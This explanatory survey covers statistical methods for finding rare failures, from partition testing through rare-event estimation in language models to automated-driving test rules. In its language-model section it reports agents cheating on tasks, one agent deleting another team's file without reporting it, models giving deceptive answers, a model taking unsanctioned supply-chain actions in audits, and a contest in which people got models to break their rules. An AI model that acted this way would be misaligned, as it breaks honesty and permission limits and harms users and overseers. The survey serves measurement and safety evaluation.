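The main alternative was partition testing, in which the tester divides the possible inputs into groups and takes at least one test from each. For the braking system, the groups might be combinations of wet or dry roads and high or low speeds. If group *i* has failure rate *p*<sub>i</sub> and gets *n*<sub>i</sub> tests, the two methods find at least one failure with these probabilities:

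$$P_{\text{random}}=1-(1-p)^n \qquad P_{\text{partition}}=1-\prod_i (1-p_i)^{n_i}$$

In 1984, Duran and Ntafos compared random testing with partition testing on simulated programs whose inputs were divided into 25 or 50 groups. Each group had a 2% chance of failing on almost every input, and otherwise failed on fewer than 5% of its inputs. The two methods did almost equally well, even though this setup seems to favour partition testing, since one test is usually enough to expose a group that almost always fails. With 25 groups, 32 random tests were as effective as 25 partition tests. By the break-even rule, partition testing was therefore worth using only if each test cost less than 28% more than a random test.

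Hamlet and Taylor (1990), in *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence*, found this result so counterintuitive that they reran the simulations, varying the number of groups, the number of tests per group and the failure rates. Random testing was always at least 80% as likely as partition testing to find a failure. Partition testing's advantage grew slightly when they made the groups with high failure rates harder to hit at random.

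In their simplest model, there are *K* groups of equal size, each group gets one test, and all the failures are in one group. If the overall failure rate is *p*, that group's failure rate is *Kp*, which is also partition testing's chance of finding a failure. Random testing with the same number of tests has a chance of 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴷ. With 25 groups and an overall failure rate of 1 in 10,000, the two chances are 0.250% and 0.2497%. The gap becomes large only when *K* is close to 1/*p*, or 10,000 in this example. Even with 10,000 groups, when partition testing is certain to find a failure, random testing has a 63% chance of finding one.

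Spreading tests evenly does almost nothing to help find a rare failure. Hamlet and Taylor concluded that partition testing gains an advantage only by putting more tests where failures are likely. Importance sampling works the same way, but it also weights the results, which partition testing doesn't do on its own.

Their simulated programs failed on about 4% of inputs on average, which they considered much too high for released software. But in the simple model, the two methods perform even more similarly when the failure rate is lower.

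Partition testing can also do worse than random testing, as Weyuker and Jeng showed in 1991. Suppose one group contains 90% of the inputs and all the failures, and a second group contains the other 10%. If a tester runs five tests in each, only five of the ten tests can find a failure. With random testing, an average of nine of the ten would come from the group that contains the failures.

Chen and colleagues describe a simple remedy, which is to give each group a number of tests proportional to its size. If group *i* contains a share *s*<sub>i</sub> of the inputs, it gets *s*<sub>i</sub>*n* tests. A weighted geometric mean never exceeds the corresponding arithmetic mean, so

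$$\prod_i (1-p_i)^{s_i}\;\le\;\sum_i s_i(1-p_i)=1-p$$

Raising both sides to the power *n* shows that partition testing is then at least as likely as random testing to find a failure, wherever the failures are. No other way of dividing the tests guarantees this for every program. The easiest version splits the inputs into *n* equal groups and draws one test from each. In an experiment with planted bugs, this was about 7.5% more effective than random testing on average. The gain is small, but it takes almost no extra work if the groups are easy to draw from.

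### How much a perfect method could cost

Böhme and Paul (2015), in *A Probabilistic Analysis of the Efficiency of Automated Software Testing*, asked how slow an ideal systematic method could be before random testing overtook it. They divided a program's inputs into *k* groups so that the inputs in each group either all fail or all pass. The ideal method tests exactly one input from each group, in random order, and each test takes *c* times as long as a random test.

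The first goal they considered is to test groups that together contain a share *x* of all inputs. (They call *x* the degree of confidence, which is unrelated to the 95% confidence used for failure rates.) The ideal method needs about *xk* tests on average, which take as long as *cxk* random tests.

Random testing wastes some tests on groups it has already tried. After *n* random tests, the chance that a group of size *s* is still untested is (1 − *s*)ⁿ, which is at most *e*<sup>−*ns*</sup>. The group therefore adds at most *se*<sup>−*ns*</sup> to the expected untested share. This quantity is largest when *s* = 1/*n*, where it equals 1/(*en*), so all *k* groups together add at most *k*/(*en*). To bring the untested share down to 1 − *x*, random testing needs at most *k*/(*e*(1 − *x*)) tests. It is faster than the ideal method whenever

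$$c>\frac{1}{e\,x\,(1-x)}$$

If all the groups are the same size, random testing wins sooner, once *c* exceeds −ln(1 − *x*)/*x*:

| Share of inputs to cover | Break-even cost, equal groups | Highest possible break-even cost |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| 90% | 2.6 | 4.1 |
| 99% | 4.7 | 37 |

If a random test takes 10 milliseconds and the goal is to cover 90% of the inputs, a systematic test that takes more than 41 milliseconds is less efficient than random testing for any program. Real systematic methods have to be faster still, because they can't identify the groups exactly and so test some twice and miss others. In *On the Efficiency of Automated Testing*, an earlier version of the work, Böhme and Paul add that the analysis behind a systematic test usually takes longer for a larger program. For such methods, random testing is more efficient above a certain program size.

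Random testing compares less well with the ideal method when failures are rare, because it seldom hits a tiny group of inputs, while the ideal method is as likely to test a tiny group as a huge one. Suppose one of *k* groups fails and contains a share *q* of the inputs, and the ideal method takes *c* times as long per test as random testing. In the time random testing runs *n* tests, the ideal method tests *n*/*c* groups, so its chance of finding the failing group is *n*/(*ck*). Random testing's chance is 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ. When *nq* is small, the two chances are equal at about *c* = 1/(*kq*). If a program has 1,000 groups and the failing one contains a millionth of the inputs, the ideal method can take up to 1,000 times as long per test and still do better.

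Böhme and Paul also propose starting with random tests and switching to the systematic method later. Early on, almost every random test lands in a new group. Later, more of them land in groups already tested, while the systematic method keeps finding new groups at a steady rate. If all the groups are the same size, the best time to switch is after *k* ln *c* random tests, where *k* is the number of groups and *c* is how many times longer the systematic method takes per test. With 100 groups and a systematic method that takes twice as long per test, the best time to switch is after 69 random tests, which cover about half the groups. In their simulations, the combination did about as well as the better of the two methods or outperformed both.

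### Random points against a grid

Random sampling can be much better than a grid if only a few parameters matter. Suppose a tester has four parameters and can run 10,000 tests. A grid tests every combination of ten values of each parameter. If failures depend only on the first parameter, and occur in a band that covers a thousandth of its range, the grid has about a 1% chance of hitting the band, because it tries only ten values of that parameter. Random sampling tries 10,000 values of it, so it will hit the band about ten times and is almost certain to hit it at least once.

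The grid would also find ten failures on average, but it would have a 1% chance of finding a thousand and a 99% chance of finding none.

Bergstra and Bengio made this argument in 2012 about choosing the settings of machine-learning models, where often only a few settings have much effect. A tester can sample randomly without knowing which ones those are.

Random sampling's advantage over a grid can disappear if every parameter matters. Suppose a failure occurs only when each of four parameters is within a particular tenth of its range. A grid with one value in each tenth of every range is certain to find the failure. Random sampling with the same number of tests leaves gaps by chance and misses the failure 37% of the time.

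### What random testing offers even when it finds fewer failures

Random tests can all run at once, but a guided search has to wait for some results before choosing the next tests. If a team has many computers but little time, random testing may finish sooner even if it takes more computing in total.

Random tests are independent, so their error bars are also simple to calculate and the number of failures is predictable. In the study by Kang and colleagues, the crash count for random testing varied by less than 5% between repetitions on every task. In the driving simulator, the crash counts for four of the five fuzzers varied by more than 40%, so a team that runs one of them once could find far fewer crashes than the published average.

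Random testing has no search settings to tune, although the tester still has to choose the distribution to sample from. Mazouni and Gotlieb tried 20 combinations of two MDPFuzz settings and found that none was best across their tasks. A tester who has to tune a method for each new system should count the tuning as part of the testing time.

Random testing is also a baseline for judging other methods. A fuzzer that finds 1,000 crashes in 12 hours is performing poorly if random testing finds 8,000 in the same time. Both methods have to use the same rules and starting conditions. Giamattei and colleagues showed that a learned adversary's lead over random testing vanished once both used the same collision sensors. In *Empirical Evaluation of Simulation-based Fuzz Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems*, Yang, Zhou and Chen ran five driving fuzzers for more than 500 hours and found that the choice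 of starting scenarios could affect how many violations they triggered. The fuzzers' original rules also differed. One counted a car as stuck after 20 seconds, and another after a minute.

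## How are rare failures of language models found and counted?

Testers can find many failures of language models by running the same tests repeatedly. For much rarer failures, they steer the model towards failing and correct their estimate for the steering, or extrapolate from the prompts that came closest to causing a failure. Experiments in 2026 used these methods to estimate probabilities as low as one in a billion, but mostly in small models and for simple events, such as a particular word appearing.

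### Two sources of chance

A language model writes its answer in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it gives every possible next token a probability and usually draws one at random. Whether a given use ends in failure therefore depends on chance in both the prompt the user sends and the answer the model draws.

Let *q(x)* be how often prompt *x* arrives in real use and *F(x)* the probability that the model fails on it. As before, the overall failure rate *p* is the average of *F(x)* over the prompts, weighted by *q(x)*. Two models with the same *p* can need very different tests. Suppose one model has a one-in-a-million chance of failing each time it answers any prompt, while the other always fails on one prompt in a million and never on the rest. A tester could find a failure in the first model by repeating the same prompt millions of times. Repeating a prompt doesn't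 help with the second model, so the tester has to try new ones.

If the tester draws *n* prompts and *m* answers to each, the variance of the estimated failure rate is

$$\frac{1}{n}\left(\mathrm{Var}[F(x)]+\frac{E[F(x)(1-F(x))]}{m}\right)$$

Sampling more answers per prompt shrinks only the second term. That term is zero for the second model, so only the number of prompts matters. The first model has a first term of zero, so only the total number of answers matters.

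A failure that is very rare per use can still happen often if a model is used heavily. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, cite a figure of more than 2.5 billion messages a day for ChatGPT. At that volume, a failure with a one-in-a-billion chance per message would happen two or three times a day on average, and a one-in-a-million failure about 2,500 times. By the rule of three, a tester would need about 3 billion random runs for a 95% chance of seeing the one-in-a-billion failure at least once.

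### Failures that repeated runs can find

Many failures of current models are much more common than that. The AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026, and it includes a test of how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), the test has 25 scenarios in 11 simulated environments, and each variant runs five times. In one example, an agent had to free up space in shared file storage. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished the task without reporting the deletion.

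The table combines figures from Gray Swan's own page with those in InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report. The right-hand column shows how many random runs give a 95% chance of seeing at least one case:

| Model | Runs with cheating | Runs needed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 373 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% | 271 |
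| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% | 72 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 36 |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | 5 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | 4 |

Testers can find failures this common without importance sampling. But the right-hand column applies to a tester who draws a new scenario at random for every run. GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.8% is an average over 25 scenarios, so the model might cheat 20% of the time in one scenario and never in the other 24. A tester would then need only fourteen runs of that scenario, but would never find the cheating by running the others.

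The rates also come from Gray Swan's scenarios, not everyday use. If real tasks offer fewer chances to cheat, models will cheat less often in everyday use.

A count of failures also depends on who or what reads the transcripts. When NIST, the American standards agency, looked for cheating in past evaluations of AI agents, people confirmed every case that its review tool had flagged as successful cheating. But NIST warns that the tool may have missed some cases, so its figures include only detected cheating.

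### Early methods

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) isolated the randomness that comes from which prompt the model receives. The model always chose its most probable next token, so its answer to a given prompt never varied. Wu and Hilton then asked how often a random prompt would make the model choose a particular token. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) reused this benchmark and describes it in detail. The models had only one, two or four layers, so it was possible to run 2³² random prompts, about 4.3 billion, for each of eight kinds of text. The resulting frequencies served as the true probabilities.

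The first of Wu and Hilton's two approaches was importance sampling over prompts, with a search that favoured prompts on which the target token scored well. For the rarest tokens, the search often found no prompt that made the model output the token, so the estimate was zero.

The second approach used activations, the numbers that a model computes internally as it processes text. It split each prompt's activations into a part that favoured the target token and a remainder, then combined every first part with every remainder. A thousand prompts give a million combinations, some of which may produce the target token even if none of the prompts did. This avoided estimates of zero, but the method assumes that the two parts are independent, which they aren't. In Parulekar and Liu's comparison, it tended to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens.

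A developer can test perhaps a thousand prompts before release, but users may send a million. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones and colleagues (2025) studied how to predict how bad the worst responses to those million prompts will be.

They estimated the failure probability of each test prompt by sampling, then used extreme value theory to extrapolate from the highest ones. For prompts with a high failure probability, they assume that the share whose failure probability exceeds *f* follows a power law:

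$$P(F(x)>f)\approx C\,(-\ln f)^{k}$$

On suitable logarithmic scales this is a straight line, so the tester can fit *C* and *k* to the most dangerous test prompts and extend the line. If the worst of *m* test prompts has failure probability *f*<sub>m</sub>, the forecast for the worst of *n* prompts is

$$-\ln f_n\approx(-\ln f_m)\left(\frac{m}{n}\right)^{1/k}$$

Suppose that among 1,000 test prompts, the worst produces a failure once in 1,000 answers and the tenth worst once in a million. The logarithm of the failure rate halves from the tenth worst prompt to the worst, so it should halve again with every tenfold increase in prompts. The forecast failure rate for the worst prompt is then about 3% among 10,000 prompts, 18% among 100,000 and 42% among a million, even though the failure hardly ever appeared in the test.

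The forecast depends heavily on the fit. If the tenth-worst prompt failed once in 10,000 answers instead of once in a million, the line would be less steep, and the forecast for a million prompts would drop from 42% to about 5%. Jones and colleagues report useful forecasts across up to three orders of magnitude of query volume. The method will underestimate the risk if real users send a dangerous kind of prompt that the test set doesn't contain.

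### Rewriting the end of a story

The methods published in 2026 mostly deal with the second kind of chance. They fix a prompt and estimate how often random sampling from the model produces a rare answer.

In February, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, adapted a method from statistical physics. They used a model with 8 million parameters that writes simple children's stories, and asked how often it would write something very hard to read. Their graded score was the automated readability index, which estimates the reading level a text requires:

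$$4.71\times\frac{\text{characters}}{\text{words}}+0.5\times\frac{\text{words}}{\text{sentences}}-21.43$$

The method works as follows:

1. Start with a complete story, cut it at a random point and let the model write a new ending.
2. If the new story is harder to read, keep it. If it is easier, keep it only with a probability that falls as the score drops. For example, with a bias of 0.5 per point, a story that scores 2 points lower has a probability of *e*⁻¹, or about 37%.
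3. Repeat this 40,000 times, then increase the bias and continue, through ten levels in all.
4. Combine the stories from all the levels with ordinary random ones, and weight each story to undo the bias.

In a second experiment, the score was the log-probability the model itself gives to the whole story. The model would almost never write a story with a very low score.

For each score, Dorman and colleagues generated about 400 million tokens with biased sampling and about the same number with plain sampling. The biased runs produced many stories with extreme scores, while plain sampling produced few or none. The biased runs also gave estimates for stories orders of magnitude rarer than those plain sampling could measure.

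Many of the hardest stories repeated a syllable such as "ru" dozens of times rather than using sophisticated language. These stories score highly because the index rises with average word length. Adding one 100-letter word to a story of 60 four-letter words raises the index by about 7 points. The search had therefore found a weakness in the score as well as the model's tendency to repeat syllables.

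The estimates for the rarest stories are uncertain. When the researchers compared their results with those from half as many steps, some estimates at the extremes differed by nearly their full size. They believe these estimates are probably of the right order of magnitude, but no one has an independent count to check them against.

*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, published in September, tested Dorman's method on events with known probabilities. The method was accurate for moderately rare events, but for those rarer than about 1 in 100,000 it found no examples and estimated their probability as zero. It cuts and rewrites a story, which makes only local changes, so it may never reach a separate group of rare answers. The developers of a rival method ran the comparison and gave Dorman's method only a modest computing budget, so longer runs might do better.

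The basic method needs only the model's answers, so outside researchers could use it on a commercial model without seeing its internals, provided the service lets them have the model continue a partly written text.

### Splitting inside the model

Parulekar and Liu's method, from July, again uses random prompts and fixed answers. It applies multilevel splitting, which is closely related to subset simulation, to activations instead of text. Small random changes are difficult to make in text because changing one word can change the whole meaning. Activations are lists of numbers, so a tester can change them as slightly as necessary.

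Before choosing a token, the model gives each one a raw score, called a logit. The graded score is a margin, the target token's logit minus the highest logit of any other token, so the model chooses the target once the margin reaches zero. The method first records the final-layer activations for a sample of ordinary prompts, rescales them and fits a heavy-tailed distribution. The stages then work much as in subset simulation, with the margin as the score, activations drawn from the fitted distribution, and small random moves guided by its slope.

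The researchers tried this on Wu and Hilton's three small models, using target tokens with probabilities from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a billion. The estimates were centred closer to the true values than those of the older activation method, but were more scattered from token to token.

The method can underestimate badly if the fitted distribution has the wrong shape at its extremes, as happened most clearly with prompts made of hexadecimal characters. The researchers traced that error to the fit rather than to poor exploration, so more random steps probably wouldn't have helped. The method may also overestimate, because it may count activations that no real text could produce.

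### Scoring an estimate of one in a billion

Comparing methods for estimating the probability of rare failures requires a measure of error, and the obvious measures work poorly. If the true probability is one in a billion, an estimate of zero has a squared error of only 10⁻¹⁸, so squared error barely penalizes it. Measuring the error in powers of ten fixes this, but then a single estimate of zero makes a method's average error infinite.

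Parulekar and Liu propose a penalty that stays finite. For a true probability *q* and an estimate *p̂*, it is

$$B(q,\hat p)=\int_q^{\hat p}\frac{t-q}{(t+\varepsilon)^{\alpha}}\,dt$$

The small constant ε keeps the penalty finite at zero, and α sets how much worse it is to underestimate than to overestimate. Multiplying each penalty by *q*<sup>α−2</sup> before averaging over many events makes being wrong by a factor of ten count about the same for a common event as for a rare one.

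With α = 1.5, an estimate ten times too low costs about as much as one ten times too high. With α = 2, it costs nearly five times as much, and for errors of a factor of 100 the ratio is about 26. (These figures ignore the small effect of ε.)

Which method does better depends on α. At α = 1.5, Parulekar and Liu's method beat the older activation method on two of the three models and tied on the third. At α = 2, the older method did better because it tends to overestimate. A developer deciding whether to release a model might reasonably prefer an overestimate to an underestimate.

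Even the values taken as true are uncertain for one-in-a-billion events. Such an event occurs only about four times in 4.3 billion prompts, so the count has a standard error of about 48%.

### Training a copy that fails more often

*Iterative Unalignment* applies importance sampling to a model's answers. Its proposal distribution is a copy of the model with slightly altered weights (the numbers a model learns in training). Because these changes affect the copy's behaviour at every token, it can simultaneously learn many different ways of producing the rare event.

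The main test events were simple. Starting from the prompt "Once upon a time", will a particular word appear in the next 10, 30 or 50 tokens? The training signal is the log-probability that the copy gives to that word at each step, which is informative even if the word never appears. Each round of training works like this:

1. The current copy writes 128 answers.
2. A training step changes its weights to make the target word more probable.
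3. A penalty pulls the copy back towards the original model's probabilities at every step, so that it doesn't settle on a few unnatural ways of producing the word.
4. The penalty becomes stronger if a few answers dominate the importance weights, and weaker if the weights are more even than necessary.

After 300 rounds, the copy stops learning and writes new answers. Each answer that contains the word counts with its importance weight.

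The researchers tested the method on GPT-2 Small, an old model with about 120 million parameters, using words that had between a 1 in 100 million and a 1 in 10 million chance of appearing within 50 tokens. The method needed about 1,100 answers to estimate the true probability to within a factor of ten in 95% of attempts, while plain sampling needed 92 million. Even including the training of the copy, the method used about 950 times less computation.

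Plain sampling can be cheaper if the event is more common. The researchers also tested combinations of words in ten-token answers, to the same accuracy:

| Event | Probability | Plain answers | Answers from the copy | Saving, with training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "the", "was", "and", in order | 1 in 390 | 1,156 | 96 | none (59 times dearer) |
| "a", "the", "king", in order | 1 in 33,000 | 99,215 | 256 | 1.4 times |
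| "the", "was", "connect", in order | 1 in 800,000 | 2.4 million | 1,152 | 35 times |
| "the", "was", "connect", any order | 1 in 270,000 | 804,821 | 4,096 | 11 times |

Training alone uses 38,400 answers, far more than the 1,156 plain answers needed for the first event. The copy had the most difficulty with the last event, because it had to learn every order in which the three words can occur.

Underestimates occur mainly because the copy misses some of the ways an event can happen. It neglects those that the training signal doesn't favour, and the penalty can't restore them. For one event with a probability of about 1 in 10 billion, most of the estimates were too low. The method still improved most over plain sampling on this event when judged by average squared error, because an underestimate can be wrong by at most 100% on that measure.

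### A graded signal for plain sampling

The researchers needed true probabilities to judge their method, and they got them from ordinary random answers. For each answer, they added up the probability that the target word would come next, at every step before it had appeared:

$$\hat p=\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}P(\text{word }v\text{ comes next}\mid\text{text before step }\ell)$$

Here *L* is the length of the answer. If the word has a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ at each of ten steps, the answer contributes 10⁻⁹ to the estimate, even if the word never appears in it. Every run therefore adds information, and the average over many runs is unbiased. For the rarest words tested with GPT-2 Small, the standard error was 0.74%. Reaching that precision by counting appearances of a one-in-a-billion word would take about 18 trillion answers.

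This is perhaps the clearest case in the language-model literature where a graded score makes plain random sampling good enough. It needs no steering, and the same answers give an estimate for every word in the vocabulary. But it works because the model outputs the probability of each word directly. An event like "the agent deleted important data" depends on the whole course of a task, so its probability can't be calculated this way.

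The altered copy may still help with events like that, because its training signal only has to favour something the failure requires, not define the failure itself. To estimate how often an agent deletes important data without permission, a tester could train the copy to issue delete commands more often, then count only the cases where the data mattered and the agent had no permission. The researchers' early experiments suggest that a broad signal like this can work, although errors grow as the signal matches the failure less closely. They haven't tested the method on a real agent.

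### Following the promising drafts

The October paper by Liu, Didier and colleagues avoids training anything. It adapts the weighted ensemble, a method that chemists use to simulate rare events such as the binding of two proteins. All the text comes from the original model, but the method spends more effort on unfinished answers that look promising:

1. Start many answers to the same prompt, and give them equal weights that add up to 1.
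2. Let the model extend each one by a few tokens.
3. Sort the unfinished answers into groups that look similar.
4. Give each group about the same number of places. A small group gets extra copies of its members, while a crowded one loses some. Share each group's total weight equally among the members that remain.
5. Repeat until the answers are complete, then add up the weights of those that fail.

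Suppose that 990 of 1,000 unfinished stories look harmless and 10 look as if they could become harmful. After step 4, each group has 500 places. Each harmless-looking story has a weight of 0.00198 and each of the others has a weight of 0.00002, so the groups' total weights are still 0.99 and 0.01. The estimate is unbiased however the tester forms the groups, but good groups make it much more precise.

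Early on, an unfinished story contains little for a toxicity classifier to judge, so the method groups stories by the model's activations, which may already help predict where the text is going. Later, it switches to the classifier's score.

The researchers first tested this on a model with 33 million parameters that writes children's stories. For one prompt, about 1 story in 80,000 was toxic. Each method had a budget of 14,336 samples, and the researchers repeated the test with 40 random seeds. When they grouped by activations and then by score, the estimates had a spread of 2.0 in 100,000, which made this method about twice as efficient as plain sampling. Using the classifier's score from the start was 0.38 times as efficient as plain sampling.

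By the same arithmetic, plain sampling with that budget would have been more precise on this prompt than the two earlier methods in the comparison, both of which learn a proposal. Its spread should be about 2.9, while theirs were 4.3 and 3.7 in 100,000.

Small differences in accuracy mean little here. One version of the weighted ensemble came within 1% of the reference value, but that value is based on only about 13 toxic stories in a million, so it could be wrong by more than a quarter.

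The researchers then tested Llama-3.1-8B, a much larger model, on prompts that try to get harmful answers. They used 1,024 samples for each method and five repetitions:

| Type of harmful answer | Reference rate | Weighted ensemble | Expected spread of plain sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disinformation | 2.59% | 2.23% ± 0.52% | 0.50% |
| Hate and harassment | 3.79% | 3.19% ± 0.76% | 0.60% |
| Illegal goods | 0.25% | 0.31% ± 0.07% | 0.16% |

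The last column is calculated from the reference rates and is not a result from the study. For the two common types, the weighted ensemble was no more precise than plain sampling would have been. It seems to have been more precise for the rarest type, although five repetitions give only a rough measure of the spread.

The method is unbiased, but in the story test the spread of the estimates was larger than their average, so most were probably too low and a few much too high. Poorly formed groups make this worse. When the researchers formed the groups at random, 91% of the runs returned zero.

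The weighted ensemble is more useful if the definition of failure changes later. Liu and colleagues set up each method to find highly toxic stories, then lowered the toxicity threshold and reused the same samples. At the lowest threshold, the true rate was about 29 in 100,000. The weighted ensemble gave estimates of 28.5 to 33 in 100,000, while the two methods with a learned proposal gave about 11 and 12. Their samples were concentrated on the original kind of failure and underrepresented the milder kinds that now counted.

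Grouping by activations requires access to the model's internals, which outsiders don't have for most commercial models. They could instead use a separate text model to group the answers, but this would probably make the estimates less precise.

### Real conversations and automated audits

All four methods need someone to specify the failure in advance, and those that work on answers also need a prompt. Developers can also look for failures in two other ways, which take opposite approaches to prompts.

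One way to find and count rare failures is to take a random sample of real conversations and have people or another model check the answers. In its system card for GPT-5, a safety report from August 2025, OpenAI reported the results of a check on conversations representative of real ChatGPT use. It found deception in about 4.8% of answers from an earlier model, o3, and 2.1% of those from GPT-5's reasoning model. Because the prompts come from actual users, the rate doesn't need to be corrected for how often each situation occurs, but it still depends on how well the checker recognises deception.

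A developer can test a model that no one has used yet by replaying old conversations and having the model write the next answer. This keeps the real mix of prompts, but only up to that answer. In a long task, the old records don't show how the user would have replied to the new answer or what the agent's next action would have done, so someone has to simulate the rest.

Even if a developer checks a random sample of 100,000 messages and finds no failures of some kind, 2.5 billion messages a day could still contain up to 75,000 such failures, by the rule of three.

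The other way is a targeted audit, in which testers build situations where they suspect a model will misbehave. Before the release of GPT-6 Astra, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) checked whether the model would exceed its permissions during a cybersecurity test, as several other models had recently done. AISI used a tool called Petri, in which language models simulate the entire test environment, so nothing GPT-6 Astra did could affect a real system. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions more often than two earlier OpenAI models.

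A few hundred runs of an audit like this can reveal failures that a random sample of chats might never contain. But the failure rate in the audit applies only to the situations the testers built. AISI also turned off the filters that normally block such actions, to see what the model would attempt without them. The rate in actual use should be lower for both reasons.

A tester can roughly estimate how often a model will fail in a given situation in real use by multiplying how common the situation is by how often the model misbehaves in realistic simulations of it. If the situation comes up in one use in 100,000, and the model misbehaves in 10% of simulations, the overall rate is about one in a million. Random samples of real traffic are a good way to estimate how common the situation is, even if they contain no failures.

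Gray Swan held a public contest in November 2026 in which 4,508 people tried to make AI models break their rules. They succeeded in 157,308 of 5.7 million attempts, or 2.8%, and the rate for individual models ranged from 0.3% to 11.4%. The participants were looking for failures and could learn from each attempt, so ordinary users would see far fewer failures per message.

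## How do evaluators divide a test budget in practice?

Evaluators of automated driving run most of their tests in simulation, use a test track to check the simulator, and use road data to learn how often each situation occurs. New UN rules will require manufacturers to justify how they select tests, but manufacturers will still choose how many tests to run and how to sample the settings. With 10,000 simulations, a reasonable plan is to use about half for tests sampled at random to match real use and half to search for failures.

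### From a catalogue to the road

An evaluation usually starts with a catalogue of scenarios. Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of new cars in Europe, publishes one for automatic braking. *An empirical comparison of combinatorial testing and search-based testing* (Klück, Li and colleagues, 2023) lists its seven types of scenario, including a stationary car ahead and a child walking out from behind an obstruction. Each type comes with ranges for settings such as speed, and the tester has to pick the exact values.

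Simulators can run thousands of these tests cheaply, but a simulator with the wrong tyre friction will be wrong in all of them. Testers therefore repeat some of the tests on a track. If the simulated car stops 2 metres short of the pedestrian and the real car stops only half a metre short, any simulated pass with a margin below about 1.5 metres is suspect.

Road data show how often each situation occurs and can reveal situations missing from the catalogue. Guidance from the University of York recommends always including some tests with a real vehicle, because tests built around known dangers are weak evidence about unknown ones.

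### What the UN rules require

UN Regulation No. 185, which covers the approval of vehicles with automated driving systems, isn't in force yet. The United Nations (2026) sent the draft to the parties to the underlying agreement on 30 July 2026, and it will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of them object within six months.

*UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage*, by Foretellix, which sells testing software, quotes the regulation's relevant clauses. A manufacturer must describe how it selects scenarios to cover reasonably foreseeable situations, and must use "appropriate techniques to explore the parameter space". It must also state the methods, metrics and targets it used to judge whether its tests cover the vehicle's operational design domain, including its boundaries. Assessors then look at the combined coverage of simulation, track tests and road tests.

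None of these clauses sets a number of tests or a sampling distribution. Foretellix writes that under the regulation "miles driven is not evidence", but the clauses it quotes don't support a claim that strong, and they include real-world testing as one of the three sources of evidence.

The drafters left this freedom on purpose. They explain in a meeting report, posted on the vehicle regulation website GlobalAutoRegs (*Automated Driving Systems*, 2026), that the regulation relies less on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria than on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case (a documented argument that the vehicle is safe) and monitoring after release. Manufacturers must also show that their simulators are credible (UN News, 2026).

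Countries are still working out how to apply the rules. In April 2026, the European Commission proposed guidance that encourages manufacturers to explain their choice of scenarios and how many they used. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), the proposal removed references to statistical methods for judging sample size. That seems a pity, since sample size is one of the few parts of a safety case an assessor can check with simple arithmetic.

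SAE, an engineering standards body, proposed letting assessors ask for scenarios missing from the manufacturer's evidence and vary the settings of those already tested, according to GlobalAutoRegs. This would make it harder to tune a car to a fixed list of tests. A first workshop on applying the regulation was held on 15 October 2026, and GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists the testing provisions among the subjects for a second phase of drafting.

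A companion text, Global Technical Regulation No. 26, also calls for simulation, track and road tests. It falls under a separate agreement, whose members include the United States. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), a notice from the American road safety agency, explains that each member then starts its own process for adopting some or all of such a text into national law. The European Union's existing rules for fully automated vehicles go further by setting parameters for the traffic scenarios that manufacturers and authorities use.

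### What ISO 34502 adds

ISO 34502 is an international standard that gives guidance on scenario-based safety tests. It covers only limited-access highways. ISO still lists the first edition, from November 2022, as current.

ISO (2022) asks testers to set a safety target first and describes two common kinds. One is a maximum error rate, for example that the car's perception software passes on a wrongly perceived object less than once in a given number of hours. The other is based on a reference driver and requires the car to prevent any accident that a competent and careful human driver could have prevented.

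How testers should draw their settings depends on the safety target. If the target is a maximum failure rate in real use, they should draw settings as often as they occur in real use, or draw them at other frequencies and weight the results to correct for the difference. If the target is a comparison with a reference driver, testers can check the car one scenario at a time, so uniform draws and guided search are also suitable.

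Under the standard, testers define the relevant range of scenarios, identify the factors that make them riskier, choose concrete tests and assign each one to a simulator, a track or the road. Its annexes on choosing parameters are optional guidance and cover how to vary them, whether there are enough traffic data to set their ranges, and constrained random testing to find unknown dangers.

This process starts from the road and the traffic, so it doesn't analyse faults specific to one car, such as a learning algorithm that misclassifies a certain object. ISO leaves these faults to companion standards that start from the system itself.

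Another companion, ISO 34505, came out in June 2025 and covers how to select and prioritise tests. In the final draft, ISO (2025) defines a scenario's exposure as the probability that it occurs, and notes that any exact combination of continuous settings has zero probability. Testers therefore have to estimate exposure for a range of settings, such as speeds between 50 and 55 km/h.

### Spreading tests more evenly

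Independent draws leave clusters and gaps by chance. Stratified sampling reduces this problem by drawing a fixed number of tests from each group of settings, as in partition testing. The groups are called strata. If each group gets tests in proportion to its share *s*<sub>i</sub> of real use, the variance of the estimated failure rate is

$$\frac{1}{n}\left(p(1-p)-\sum_i s_i(p_i-p)^2\right)$$

where *p*<sub>i</sub> is the failure rate in group *i*. The sum is the improvement over independent draws, and it is tiny when failures are rare. Suppose a tenth of all encounters happen at night, when 1 in 100 fails, and the rest happen by day, when 1 in 10,000 fails. Proportional strata lower the variance by less than 1%.

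The tester gains much more by giving extra tests to the dangerous group. The best number for each group is proportional to

$$s_i\sqrt{p_i(1-p_i)}$$

which in this example puts slightly more than half the tests at night. After weighting each group by its share of real use, the tester needs only about a third as many tests for the same precision. Setting these numbers takes a rough idea of the failure rates in advance.

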